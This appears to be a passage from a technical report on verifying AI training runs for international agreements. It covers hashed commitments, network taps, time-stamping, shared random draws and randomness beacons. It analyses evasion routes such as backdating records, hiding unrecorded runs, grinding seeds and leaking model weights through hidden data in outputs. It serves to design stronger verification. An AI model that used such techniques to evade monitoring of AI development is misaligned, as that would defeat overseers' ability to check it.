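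*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device that would do this at the edge of a data center. Optical splitters would give the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover could confirm that only hashes leave the building.

The prover and the verifier would have to agree on how much traffic goes into each hash. Hashing every packet separately takes the most storage and can give away secrets. If a packet's contents are predictable except for one token, the verifier can hash a version with each of the roughly 200,000 tokens a model can produce and look for a match. A single hash for a month of traffic would need hardly any storage, but the verifier would have to recompute a month of work to check it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, with deliberately wasteful settings, a data center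 with 100,000 chips would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. Even then, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center.

That estimate is for a data center that answers users' requests. Training is harder to record because much of the traffic runs between chips and never reaches the cluster's edge. Taps there would capture the data going in and the models coming out, but the prover could still invent the steps between. Cankaya suggests either accepting a perimeter as large as the whole cluster or tapping the internal links that carry weight updates and checkpoints. Those links are so fast that the taps would probably have to sample the traffic, and engineers don't yet know whether optical splitters work reliably on them.

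Information may also leave by other routes, such as radio signals or power lines, which guards and sensors would have to block. Even on a monitored link, a model's answers can carry hidden data if re-runs tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Requiring re-runs to reproduce the answers exactly could prevent most of this leakage. The gateway is still a design, and its inventors say it needs testing on real hardware.

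### Runs that nobody recorded

A commitment covers only the runs that the prover recorded. Suppose the prover trains one model honestly, commits to all 10,000 segments of that run, and trains a forbidden model in another building. The verifier could re-run every committed segment without finding anything wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing as separate goals. Shavit warns that companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large runs without proving that they had not trained other models in secret.

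Shavit's chip inspections address this by making the prover account for every snapshot an inspector finds, even those from small runs, because the verifier cannot tell how large a run was from one piece of the weights. The inspector also needs a complete list of chips to sample from. Shavit proposes tracking each chip from the factory to its owner, which seemed feasible in 2023 because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Older chips without the logging features and any chips the agreement exempts for other scientific work would remain a gap.

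Taps at the edge of a data center do not directly prevent a hidden run inside it, but they make it harder to get the results out. Cankaya would add resource accounting, which compares the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total work from physical measurements such as power use. A large difference from the recorded work would suggest the chips had done something the prover did not declare. Neither method covers a data center the verifier does not know about, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem, partly for intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

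### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates its own training data. It attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from the results, so the data for step 5,000 depend on weights that do not exist until after step 4,999. The prover therefore cannot commit to those data before the run. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend precommitment to this case, and Choi and colleagues say that their method does not apply to it.

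One version of the protocol is for a prover that receives datasets one after another and trains on each before seeing the next. The prover makes a new training seed from each dataset. This works only if each dataset is large enough that the prover cannot try different versions of it until the seed gives a convenient data order.

For reinforcement learning, a prover could still commit in advance to the starting model, the tasks, the scoring code and the random numbers used to generate answers. It could then commit to each batch of answers before training on it. That would stop it from rewriting a batch later, but not from including answers that the model never produced. To catch this, the verifier would have to regenerate the answers as well as re-run the training.

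Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce a model's output exactly if the prover records the weights, the software, the type of chip, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size at each pass. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task would then follow from what the prover had already committed to, and the prover would have little room to fabricate them. Tasks that involve live websites or human ratings would not repeat in the same way, so the prover would have to commit to the outside responses as they arrived. Choi and colleagues and *OVIG* used fixed datasets in their experiments, so they did not test reinforcement learning.

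## Proving when a commitment was made

A prover that can backdate its commitments can wait for the draw, forge a record to suit it, and claim to have hashed that record the day before. The hash doesn't show when it was computed, because the same file produces the same hash on any day.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes how to prove when a document was created. To show that it was created after a given moment, its author includes something nobody could have predicted before then. To show that it was created before a given moment, the author uses it to cause an event that other people observe at that moment, such as the printing of its hash in a newspaper. In a training record, the unpredictable item can be a fresh value from a public randomness beacon, and the observed event can be the delivery or publication of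 the commitment.

The latest time the commitment could have been made shows whether it came before the draw, and the earliest limits how long the prover had to prepare a false record.

### An example with clock times

In the example run of 10,000 segments over 100 days, each segment takes 14 minutes and 24 seconds. Suppose the prover must commit to each segment separately and shuffle that segment's data using the newest beacon value.

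| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The beacon publishes a value. The prover shuffles the data with it and starts training. |
| 12:14:24 | The segment ends. |
| 12:14:40 | The prover sends the hash of the segment's record. |
| 12:14:42 | The verifier receives the hash and notes the time. |
| 12:20:00 | The beacon publishes the value that decides whether the verifier re-runs this segment. |

The prover could not have known the data order before 12:00:00, and it could not change the record after 12:14:42. These times are 14 minutes and 42 seconds apart, and honest training takes all but 18 seconds of that.

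The prover can still cheat during the gap. It can invent an ending checkpoint in seconds, or use a second set of chips to train another version and commit to whichever it prefers. But it has to choose before 12:20, without knowing whether the verifier will check the segment, so it faces the usual chance of being caught.

If the prover only attached the beacon value to a finished record, the gap could shrink to a few seconds but would prove much less, because the prover could add the newest value to a record it forged last month and send off the hash. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, describes the same limit for signed messages. If the verifier supplies a random number and the signer signs it along with a message, the signature must be newer than the number, but the message may be older. The beacon value therefore has to affect the training itself. For example,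 the prover could commit in advance to the dataset and the shuffling rule, and let the beacon value determine the order of the data.

The wait between the deadline and the draw has to be longer than any plausible clock error. If the verifier's clock is six minutes slow, a hash that arrives at 12:20:30, after the draw, goes into the log as 12:14:30, before the deadline.

Buldas, Laud and colleagues (1998), in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*, argue that time-stamping can at best prove which of two records came first. A spot check needs little more than proof that the commitments came before the random seed. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project of the US standards agency NIST, allows a beacon to mix outside values into its output. If one of those values were a hash covering all the commitments, a seed taken from that output would prove the order without relying on clocks.

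### Signed dates, receipts and time-stamping authorities

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key approved a file, but not when. A prover can sign a record on Friday and date it Monday, and the signature will still be valid. Barker therefore gives no weight to a signing time unless the verifier has another reason to trust it. A signed date can help when the worry is that an outsider altered the record, but here the prover is the suspect and holds the key. The prover might also disown a genuine signature later by claiming that someone stole the key.

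The simplest independent evidence is the verifier's own record of when the commitment arrived. The verifier needs to trust only its own clock and records. But other governments would have to take its word, and a dishonest verifier could claim that an on-time commitment came late or never arrived. An immediate signed receipt would protect the prover. If the verifier refused to send one, the prover could publish the commitment before the draw.

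A state that controls the network gains nothing by slowing its own message, because that only makes the commitment late. It might instead cut the connection, wait for the random draw, and then blame the outage for the late commitment. An agreement could treat every late commitment as missing, or take the seed from a beacon value published after the commitment arrives. The second rule avoids penalizing an honest prover for a real outage, but it gives a dishonest prover more time to forge records.

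A time-stamping authority can give outsiders evidence of when a commitment was made. It receives the hash, adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2021) define such an authority as a trusted third party. Outsiders have to trust it completely, because a state that controls the authority can order it to sign an old date, and nothing in the hash or the signature would reveal this. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could do the same. Buldas and colleagues note that a leaked key therefore casts doubt on older time-stamps too.

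Requiring timestamps from two authorities, one chosen by each side, is safer than relying on one. If at least one authority is honest, the record must have existed by the later of the two dates.

### Linking the time-stamps together

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to keep a dishonest authority from issuing false dates. Their solution links each time-stamp to the one before it. In the simplified form that Buldas and colleagues use, the link for the nth document is

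Lₙ = H(Hₙ ‖ Lₙ₋₁)

where Hₙ is a hash of the document and its number. Each link depends on every earlier one. To slip a document in between Monday's stamps, the authority would have to change all the later links, which its other clients already hold. A suspicious verifier can ask those clients for their stamps and follow the chain in either direction. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only possible fraud was a false chain long enough to exhaust the verifier.

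*Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (Just, 1998) describes an easier way to backdate a stamp. Suppose the authority issued stamp 200 on Monday and has reached stamp 500 by Friday. The prover's government then orders the authority to issue a second stamp 201, dated Monday and linked to stamp 200, which creates a fork in the chain. A verifier that follows the chain backward from the false stamp finds genuine Monday stamps, and one that follows it forward finds whatever the authority has since added to the new branch.

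The client with stamp 200 could expose the fraud, because the authority told it who came next. The prover can guard against this by regularly stamping meaningless files. If one of them received the original stamp 201, the name matches. A verifier can still detect the fork, because two stamps have the same number and no chain of links connects them, but not by checking only the dates and the neighboring stamps.

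Regular publication limits how far a commitment can be backdated. Bayer and colleagues proposed combining many clients' hashes in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries around the world would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has run a linked chain since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), and its hashes have appeared in *The New York Times*. Once a root is in print, a state that controls the authority can't insert anything before it, so with weekly publication it can backdate by at most a week. The verifier has to trust that copies survive somewhere the state cannot reach.

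Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme that needs no authority. The document's hash determines which k witnesses from a public list must sign and date it. To get a false date, the prover must find a version of its record whose hash selects only witnesses it controls. If it controls a share c of the list, this takes (1/c)^k tries on average. A prover that controls half the list needs about a million tries when there are 20 witnesses, which is a trivial amount of hashing if it can vary an unimportant number in its record. With 128 witnesses, the search becomes infeasible. If the prover controlled 90 percent of the list, the same protection would require about 840 witnesses for each commitment.

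A verifier may challenge a record years later, so its time-stamp also has to remain valid after the cryptography behind it is broken. The prover can renew the stamp with a stronger hash function before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta's original method renewed only the certificate, so someone who could find two files with the same old hash could attach the certificate to a different record. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by requiring the new stamp to cover the record and its certificate together.

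### Public logs and split views

A modern version of the linked chain is a public log to which the operator can only add entries. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose falsely issued website certificates, under a system called Certificate Transparency. The operator keeps all entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs its current root. The operator can use a short list of hashes to prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

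A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, showing the verifier one commitment and other governments another. Each log looks sound on its own. This is called a split view, and Just's fork is an early example. Comparing roots exposes it, because two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove the fraud to anyone. A state that controls the network can try to keep the two audiences from comparing roots, but a single exchange through an embassy would be enough to catch it. The state would have to prevent such exchanges indefinitely, because the two logs can never be merged again.

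Witnesses can do the comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the new tree extends the old one. The verifier accepts a root only if at least q of the n witnesses have signed it, so two conflicting roots can both be accepted only if at least 2q − n witnesses signed both.

If a log has ten witnesses and requires seven signatures, a prover that controls three witnesses cannot create a split view, because that would take four dishonest witnesses. It also cannot block the log by refusing to sign, because the other seven witnesses are enough. If every witness adds the time to its signature, the verifier can conclude that the commitment existed by the fourth-earliest of the seven times, because at least one of the four earliest must come from an honest witness.

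All this depends on counting correctly who controls whom. If the prover's government can lean on a fourth witness, the protection is gone.

### Blockchains

A blockchain is a public log that many computers extend one block at a time, with no single operator. In *Verifiable Random Sampling*, Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) use one to establish both the earliest and latest times an answer could have been produced. Their protocol has to show that a quantum computer answered a problem before anyone could have worked it out on an ordinary machine. It generates the problem from the hash of the latest block, so nobody could have started early, and the answer must appear in the chain within a set time. Yeoh and colleagues note that any public bulletin board with reliable times and fresh random values would also work.

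To stop a party from posting many answers and later pointing to the one it likes best, the protocol also has the verifier take the first valid answer posted after a time the verifier has specified. A prover could use the same trick with training records by posting several commitments for one segment and choosing which to open after the draw, unless the agreement counts only the first.

The verifier must trust that no one party controls most of the computing power or money that secures the chain, rather than trust an authority. A state with that much control could replace recent blocks, so it is prudent to wait until several more have followed before making the draw. A state could more cheaply take control of the verifier's internet connection and show it an outdated or false version of the chain. The verifier can guard against this by comparing block hashes over several independent routes.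 It should also record when blocks arrive, because the producer of a block writes the time in it and Bitcoin's rules tolerate errors of an hour or more.

### Timing the hashes from a network tap

The network taps in Cankaya's design could easily timestamp each hash, but Cankaya rules this out because nobody can check the last digits of a very precise timestamp. The taps operate on the verifier's behalf, and a malicious tap could use those digits to leak the prover's secrets. At 1,000 hashes a second, ten uncheckable bits in each timestamp would carry 108 megabytes a day.

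Both sides therefore record when each hash arrives. Cankaya and colleagues expect each hash to reach both sides at almost the same time, so neither side can change a time in its log without contradicting the other's log. If the logs conflicted, an outsider could not tell from them which was false, so it would help if the sides exchanged signed copies of their logs before each draw.

A tap could also leak information by sending hashes slightly early or late. To prevent this, a device controlled by the prover forwards the hashes in batches or at random times. The verifier's equipment receives a copy of the output and can confirm that the device changed nothing. The delay widens the gap between the bounds. If the device releases one batch a minute, a hash may be a minute old when it arrives, so the draw has to wait long enough to cover that delay.

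Tapping network traffic also narrows the gap. Haber and Stornetta point out that a time-stamp normally shows only that a document is not backdated, because its author may have kept it for years before stamping it. The exception is a record stamped as it is created, such as a phone call that the exchange links to the previous call before connecting it. A tap does the same for network traffic and establishes when data crossed the wire, although the prover could still send an old file.

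The hashes have to leave the prover's building to reach the verifier, so the prover might drop the ones it does not want checked. As an extra safeguard, Cankaya suggests that the taps sign the roots of a Merkle mountain range, a row of Merkle trees that can add new hashes without rebuilding the old trees. Suppose the tap signs a root after 5,000 hashes and the prover removes one of them. The root that the verifier computes from the remaining 4,999 will not match the signed one, and the prover cannot forge a signed root that matches without the tap's key. If the prover drops the signed root as well, the next signed root also covers the missing hash.

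The prover would then have to block every later root, and the verifier would notice that roots had stopped arriving. To protect the last hashes of a run, the tap would have to send roots on a fixed schedule, even when there was no traffic. The signatures could carry hidden data, because the prover can recompute a hash but not a signature. A signature method that allows only one valid signature for each root would prevent this.

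## Who draws the sample: the inspector, both sides or a public source

The simplest way to choose the segments is for the verifier to draw a list in private after the commitment arrives, then send it to the prover. For example, in the basic protocol of Zhao and colleagues, the prover trains in stages and posts a hash of the weights at the end of each one. The verifier then uses "her own secret" to draw a set number of stages, with every stage equally likely, and re-runs them.

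The verifier's secret must be independent of the random numbers used in training. In this protocol, a public seed determines the order of the training data, and the prover needs that seed to train. If the verifier drew its list from the same seed, the prover would know the list from the start. *OVIG* makes the same separation. Its audit seed selects the intervals to open but does not affect how the committee re-runs them.

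A private draw protects the verifier well. If the verifier generates its random number only after the commitment arrives, the prover cannot steal it beforehand and has only the usual odds of escaping a random check. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on small networks, checking 50 of 1,000 stages caught almost every partly forged record and took each verifier about 6 percent of the original training time.

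### Why others may not accept a private draw

The prover may suspect that the verifier is choosing segments to learn its secrets instead of drawing them at random. Every checkpoint contains a full copy of the model, so a verifier that wants to steal the finished model needs only the last segment. In the running example, an honest draw of 300 segments out of 10,000 includes the last one 3 percent of the time. If the last segment is on the list, the prover can't tell whether the verifier drew it at random or picked it deliberately.

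Subtler targeting is even harder to prove. Suppose 100 of the segments use a training method that the prover wants to keep secret. An honest draw picks three of them on average. A verifier that deliberately picked eight would see far more of the method than it should, but an honest draw also picks eight or more about 1 percent of the time. The same problem arises with models in use, where Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a random sample of prompts. A verifier that could tell whose prompts they were might pick those from a particular ministry.

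How much this matters depends on what the verifier gets to see. In Scher and Thiergart's version of partial re-running, the prover sends its entire transcript to a data center that both sides trust, so keeping the prover's secrets safe depends on that data center's security, whichever segments the verifier picks.

Nuclear weapons researchers have looked for ways to let an inspector choose freely without learning a warhead's design. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), the host country loads neutron detectors in advance with the negative image of a reference warhead. The inspector decides at random which detectors go with which warhead. If the warheads are identical, each exposure fills in the negative, and the detectors show only random counts around a known average. The inspector could have generated such counts without measuring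 a warhead, so they reveal nothing about the design. The host can't prepare special detectors for a fake warhead because it doesn't know which detectors the inspector will pair with that warhead. But the method assumes that the inspector follows the procedure.

A sealed cluster that reports only whether a segment passed would offer similar protection. An honest prover expects every segment to pass, so the verifier would learn nothing extra by choosing particular segments.

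The inspected side can also make its own random checks. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that inspectors bring n copies of their equipment and let the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors have rigged two copies, the chance that the host takes apart neither is 2/(n(n − 1)), or 1 in 45 for ten copies. A prover could use this method to check the network taps or re-run hardware that a verifier wants to install.

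Private draws also become awkward when several verifiers have to accept one result. If three governments each drew 300 segments, the prover would have to open about 870 different segments, almost three times as many as with a shared list. The reports would be hard to compare because they would mostly cover different segments. Zhao and colleagues have five verifiers re-run the same stages so that a false report stands out against the others.

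A pass is less convincing than a failure to outsiders who judge the check later. Anyone allowed to repeat a failed re-run can confirm the failure, however the verifier chose the segment. But a bribed verifier could have secured a pass by picking only honestly recorded segments.

### Committing the verifier to its seed

The verifier can partly address this suspicion by committing to a seed before it sees the prover's commitment. It chooses a random number s and sends the prover the hash of s. The prover then commits to the training record, the verifier reveals s, and both sides compute the challenge from s by a public rule. If the revealed number doesn't match the hash, everyone can see that the verifier changed it.

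The verifier can still choose s. Because it knows the segment numbers in advance, it could try about 33 seeds and commit to one whose list includes the last segment. To prevent this, the two sides can compute the challenge from both s and the prover's Merkle root R, as H(s ‖ R). Neither side knows the other's value when it fixes its own.

A verifier that never expects to find cheating has little reason to do the work. In Zhao and colleagues' full protocol, the prover therefore trains a secret random selection of stages with different random numbers, and verifiers earn a reward for each of these stages they identify. The prover makes a similar commitment to its selection by posting a hash of it along with the training record. It reveals the selection only after the verifiers have committed to their findings, so neither side can adjust its answers to match the other's.

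Someone can steal a seed s that the verifier commits to in advance. If the challenge depends only on s, a prover that steals it knows every segment that will be checked and is certain to escape detection. Adding R helps little, because the prover can then grind. With 100 false segments and 300 checks, it would need about 21 tries on average to find a list that misses all the false segments.

A verifier that committed to a seed before a 100-day run would have to keep it secret for 100 days. Committing shortly before the prover's deadline is safer because the seed then has to stay secret for only hours or minutes.

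The seed must also be too long to guess. If s were a six-digit number, the prover could hash all million possibilities and see which one matched. Even 20 digits would be too few, since Bitcoin's miners together compute more than 10²⁰ hashes a second. A random 256-bit number is long enough.

### Combining numbers from both sides

If each side contributes a random number, neither has to trust the other's. The usual way to combine them is the bitwise sum, written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the verifier contributes 1011 and the prover 0110, the sum is 1101.

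The sum is uniform, meaning that every value is equally likely, if at least one contribution is uniform and independent of the rest. Let X be a uniform number of b bits and Y the sum of all the other contributions, which may be as biased as their authors like. For any possible result z,

P(X ⊕ Y = z) = Σ P(Y = y) · P(X = z ⊕ y) = Σ P(Y = y) · 2^(−b) = 2^(−b)

where the sums run over all values y. Whatever Y is, exactly one value of X leads to z, and that value has the same probability as any other. A prover that always contributes 0000 gains nothing, because the result is then simply the verifier's random number.

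The rule fails if one side sees the other's number before choosing its own. If the prover knows that the verifier has contributed 1011 and wants the result to be 0001, it can contribute 1010. Even copying the verifier's number would make the result predictable, because two identical numbers always add up to 0000.

In the multi-verifier version of Zhao and colleagues' protocol, the last verifier to broadcast can influence which training stages are checked. Each of the five verifiers openly broadcasts a random number, and the shared seed can be a hash of the numbers' bitwise sum. The verifiers commit to their findings before revealing them, but not to their random numbers, so the last one to broadcast has already seen the other four. The hash prevents it from setting the seed directly, but it can try different numbers and see which stages each would select. If it is working with a prover that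 falsified 100 of 1,000 stages, and the verifiers check 50, it needs about 220 tries on average to find a selection that misses all the false ones.

Zhao and colleagues calculate that the verifiers must check 60 percent more stages if one of the five colludes with the prover, and 300 percent more if two do. These figures account for false reports but not for a manipulated draw.

The last contributor's influence is limited. In the standing example with 300 checks, a prover with a trillion tries could hide roughly 870 false segments out of 10,000. It could not feasibly hide 5,000, because the chance that a random list misses them all is less than 1 in 2³⁰⁰.

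The contributors can prevent this kind of search by committing to their numbers before anyone reveals one. The last contributor to reveal can then no longer change its number, but can still withhold it if it dislikes the result.

### Dice in public: the example of election audits

American election officials already use a public draw to check records they fixed beforehand. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported count. They add ballots until the sample provides strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand.

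In November 2026, state employees in Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start an audit covering 20 counties, as WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported. Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit the same month. Sixteen states already used the method, according to Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026).

Colorado's procedure closely resembles the one proposed for training records. Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out these steps for counties whose machines keep a record of each ballot:

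| Deadline or date | Step |
|---|---|
| 32 days before the election | The state publishes the risk limit, the highest acceptable chance of missing a wrong outcome. For statewide contests it is at most 5 percent. |
| Friday after the election | The state chooses which contests to audit. |
| Day 10 after the election, 2 p.m. | Each county uploads its list of ballots and the machine's reading of every ballot, with a hash of each file. |
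| Day 13 | The state holds a public meeting and rolls dice to make the seed. |
| Day 13, 11:59 p.m. | The state publishes the list of ballots to check. |

The seed has at least 20 digits, each from one roll of a ten-sided die. The state randomly picks members of the public at the meeting to take turns rolling, and uses its own staff only if no one from the public attends. The digits go into the seed in the order of the rolls. Otherwise, an official could rearrange them afterward and choose from an enormous number of seeds.

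Officials publish the seed immediately and feed it into a public generator based on SHA-256. Anyone with the seed and the counties' ballot lists can recompute the selection. Twenty digits are enough because officials create the seed only after the counties have uploaded their files, so it doesn't need to be secret.

In an election audit, officials choose which contests to check, considering how close the result was and whether there is any cause for concern. Only the ballots are chosen at random. A training agreement could likewise let the verifier choose which runs to check and then select segments from them at random.

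Colorado has followed this order in practice. In 2025, counties counted ballots until November 14 and the state drew the seed on November 17, according to the Colorado Department of State (2025). In 2026, Boulder County scheduled its first ballot retrieval for July 14, the day after the draw. An amendment in the Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025) also requires counties to upload a hashed copy of the machine records on election night. This copy is meant to help estimate sample sizes, but it also gives the state an earlier version to compare with the later one.

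The hashes fix the machine's records but not the paper ballots, which someone could still alter after the list comes out. Colorado therefore requires sealed containers and custody logs, and at least two audit board members from different parties must retrieve the ballots or watch staff do it. A training record is easier to protect from later alteration because the hash covers the files that the verifier will open.

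Rival states would also lack an official both trusted to run the meeting. Each side could bring its own die, and the two could roll under covers at the same time, add the digits, and keep only the last digit of the sum. As with the bitwise sum, the result is uniform if either die is fair and neither side can change its roll after seeing the other's. Other governments would still have to trust what the people in the room reported.

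### The options compared

The seed can also come from outside both parties. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using a future block hash, and a public randomness beacon would serve the same purpose. Alternatively, the prover can compute the challenge from its own commitment, without any outside input.

The last column of the table covers an interruption of the draw itself, not a prover's refusal to open a listed segment.

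| Source of the challenge | Who can predict it before the prover commits | Who can steer it | Who can check the draw | What happens if one party stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's private draw | Nobody, if the verifier draws after the commitment | The verifier | Only the verifier | No draw takes place if the verifier stops |
| Joint draw, with numbers committed before anyone reveals | Nobody, unless the numbers leak or all contributors collude | The last to reveal, by refusing | Each contributor; outsiders who trust at least one of them | The draw stalls unless the agreement provides a substitute |
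| Public beacon | The operator, if it is dishonest | The operator, if it is dishonest | Anyone can recompute the list, but must trust the beacon's number | The prover and verifier cannot stop it, but a beacon failure requires a substitute |
| Computed from the prover's commitment alone | The prover | The prover, by grinding | Anyone can recompute the list, but not see how many versions the prover tried | The draw needs nobody but the prover |

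## Public randomness beacons: NIST, drand and quantum sources

In 1983 the computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed a public "beacon" that would publish a signed, timestamped random integer at regular intervals. Parties who did not trust each other could use the numbers to sign contracts, for example. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a case much like a training spot check, in which an auditor tests a random sample of a producer's goods. With a beacon, neither the auditor nor the producer controls the draw, but the beacon's operator could leak or rig it.

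### The NIST beacon

NIST started a prototype beacon in September 2013 and moved it to the format that Kelsey and colleagues describe in 2018. Every minute the beacon publishes a record called a pulse, which contains a 512-bit random output. The pulse for 12:20:00 takes shape in five steps:

1. After 12:19:00, the beacon's computer takes 512 bits from each of at least two random number generators. NIST has three, one of which detects photons. The computer hashes the bits together to get a "local value", which it will publish at 12:21.
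2. It puts the hash of that local value into the 12:20 pulse as an advance commitment. It also adds the local value for 12:20, whose hash went out at 12:19.
3. It adds the output of the previous pulse and the first outputs of that pulse's hour, day, month and year.
4. A separate security device signs the pulse.
5. The computer hashes everything in the pulse, including the signature, to get the output. It releases the pulse at 12:20:00 or slightly later. If it has not done so by 12:20:15, it must skip that minute.

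Write rᵢ for the local value in pulse i, Cᵢ for the advance commitment and Rᵢ for the output. Then

Cᵢ = H(rᵢ₊₁) and Rᵢ = H(… ‖ rᵢ ‖ … ‖ Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ … ‖ Cᵢ ‖ … ‖ signature)

where the dots stand for the remaining fields, such as the timestamp.

| Part of the pulse | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Several generators | One faulty or sabotaged generator makes the output predictable | The operator reads or replaces them all |
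| Advance commitment | The operator changes its local value after seeing another beacon's | The operator leaks the value, or refuses to publish it |
| Signature | An outsider publishes false pulses | The operator, or a thief with its key, signs false pulses |
| Chain of past outputs | Someone alters an old pulse without changing every later one | The operator keeps two chains and shows them to different people |
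| Occasional outside values | The operator calculates pulses beyond the next outside value | The operator calculates every pulse up to that point |

The links to the first pulse of each hour, day, month and year let a user check that two pulses 50 years apart belong to the same chain by looking at fewer than 200 pulses. In the original format, a check from 2013 to 2018 took more than two million pulses.

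None of this stops the operator from learning an output before the public does. Even if the operator follows every rule, the 12:20 output can exist inside the machine for almost a minute before its release, and the 12:20 local value for almost two minutes. Anyone with access to the machine could pass either value to the prover, so the prover's commitment would have to arrive before the machine generates them.

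A dishonest operator could learn outputs much further ahead by calculating and signing years of pulses in advance, then releasing them on schedule. Adding outside values, such as the result of a public lottery, limits this because nobody can calculate later pulses without them. If the beacon added one every week, the operator could still know the outputs up to a week ahead.

The operator could also rig the draw by grinding. Changing the local value for 12:21 changes the 12:20 output, so the operator could try different values until the challenge missed the false segments of a prover it wanted to help.

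Kelsey and colleagues list five rules for generating, timing and numbering the pulses, which they call "promises" because outsiders generally cannot tell whether the operator keeps them. Testing the published numbers would not help, because a sequence can pass the standard statistical tests and still be perfectly predictable to anyone who has a copy (Merkulov and Arnon, 2026, *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments*).

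NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, so China could not rely on its beacon alone to check American training runs. The US government could tell American developers in advance which segments to prepare. If the United States were checking Chinese runs, China would have to worry that American officials might steer the draw toward the segments they most wanted to see. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022) reports that the discovery of a backdoor in a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency has already damaged public trust in centralized beacons.

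### drand and the League of Entropy

drand is a beacon that many organizations run together, so that no single operator can predict it. It has been running since 2019. Its operators, the League of Entropy, are a voluntary group that includes the internet company Cloudflare, the Ethereum Foundation and the Swiss university EPFL.

drand's *Concepts* describes how the members first create a signing key that none of them ever holds in full. Each member's server, called a node, generates random numbers and sends every other node an encrypted share. The nodes check the shares they receive and report any that are missing or wrong. The sender must then publish the disputed share so that everyone can check it. Each node then combines its valid shares into one share of the group's private key, and all the nodes can calculate the matching public key.

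In every round, each node uses its share to sign a common message, which produces a partial signature. In drand's quicknet network, the message depends only on the round number. Anyone who collects a minimum number of partial signatures, called the threshold, can combine them into the group's full signature, check it with the public key, and hash it to get the random number.

Suppose there are three nodes with a threshold of two, and the private key is 7. The key is the height at which the line p(z) = 7 + 3z crosses zero on the z-axis, and the nodes' shares are the heights at 1, 2 and 3:

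p(1) = 10, p(2) = 13, p(3) = 16

One share says nothing about where the line crosses, because lines of any slope can pass through a single point. Two shares fix the line. To sign a round, the nodes convert its number to a value h and raise h to the power of their shares, which gives h¹⁰, h¹³ and h¹⁶. Any two of these are enough to calculate h⁷, the full signature:

- Nodes 1 and 2: (h¹⁰)² × (h¹³)⁻¹ = h²⁰⁻¹³ = h⁷
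- Nodes 2 and 3: (h¹³)³ × (h¹⁶)⁻² = h³⁹⁻³² = h⁷

For a larger threshold t, the line becomes a curve that takes t points to fix. *Beyond Leaderless* (2026) gives the general formula. If node i holds the share at position αᵢ and its partial signature is σᵢ, the full signature is

σ = ∏ σᵢ^λᵢ, where λᵢ = ∏ (−αⱼ)/(αᵢ − αⱼ)

The first product runs over the nodes whose signatures are being combined, and the second runs over the same nodes except i. In practice the private key is a very large number that nobody can feasibly work out from the signatures. drand uses Boneh–Lynn–Shacham (BLS) signatures, which rely on a pairing, an operation on points of certain elliptic curves. The pairing lets anyone check a partial or full signature without knowing the secret used to produce it.

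Each round has only one valid signature, whichever nodes contribute to it. A node can send its correct partial signature or withhold it, but a false one fails verification. The private key and the round number completely determine the random number, so no group of nodes can change it, whatever its size. A group below the threshold also cannot predict it.

However, a group that reaches the threshold can pool its shares once to calculate the private key, and then predict every future number. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, notes that nobody would see the attack and that the beacon could not recover from it. A prover with that key would know the seed for its spot check before committing. Adding the prover's Merkle root to the seed would not help, because the prover could try different roots until it got a seed that suited it.

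The League regularly gives its members new shares of the same private key in a ceremony called resharing. Karma, a site that tracks grants, lists one for each quarter of 2026. An intruder who steals shares one at a time has to reach the threshold before the next ceremony makes the old shares useless for signing. But resharing doesn't help if someone has already calculated the private key. It also relies on members deleting their old shares, because enough shares from the same period still reveal the key. Only a new private key would remove these risks, and users would then have to switch to a new public key.

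Quicknet started in August 2023 and publishes a number every three seconds. According to drand, its threshold at launch was 12 of 22 nodes. In March 2025, Bonneau gave a threshold of 11 of 20 for the League's older network, which publishes every 30 seconds and runs on the same nodes. Drand's undated page *Join us as a partner!* puts the League's membership at 15 organizations. If each ran one node, the threshold would be at least eight, because drand requires more than half of the nodes.

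The same high threshold makes the network easier to stop. With 20 nodes and a threshold of 11, ten missing nodes are enough to halt it. drand's *Security Model* describes a subtler attack, in which an attacker runs one node and cuts off nine others. The ten remaining honest nodes are one short of the threshold, so the attacker can collect their partial signatures, add its own and see the random number before anyone else. The attacker can't change the number but can delay its release. A spot check should therefore set the prover's deadline by the round's scheduled time, even if the number appears late.

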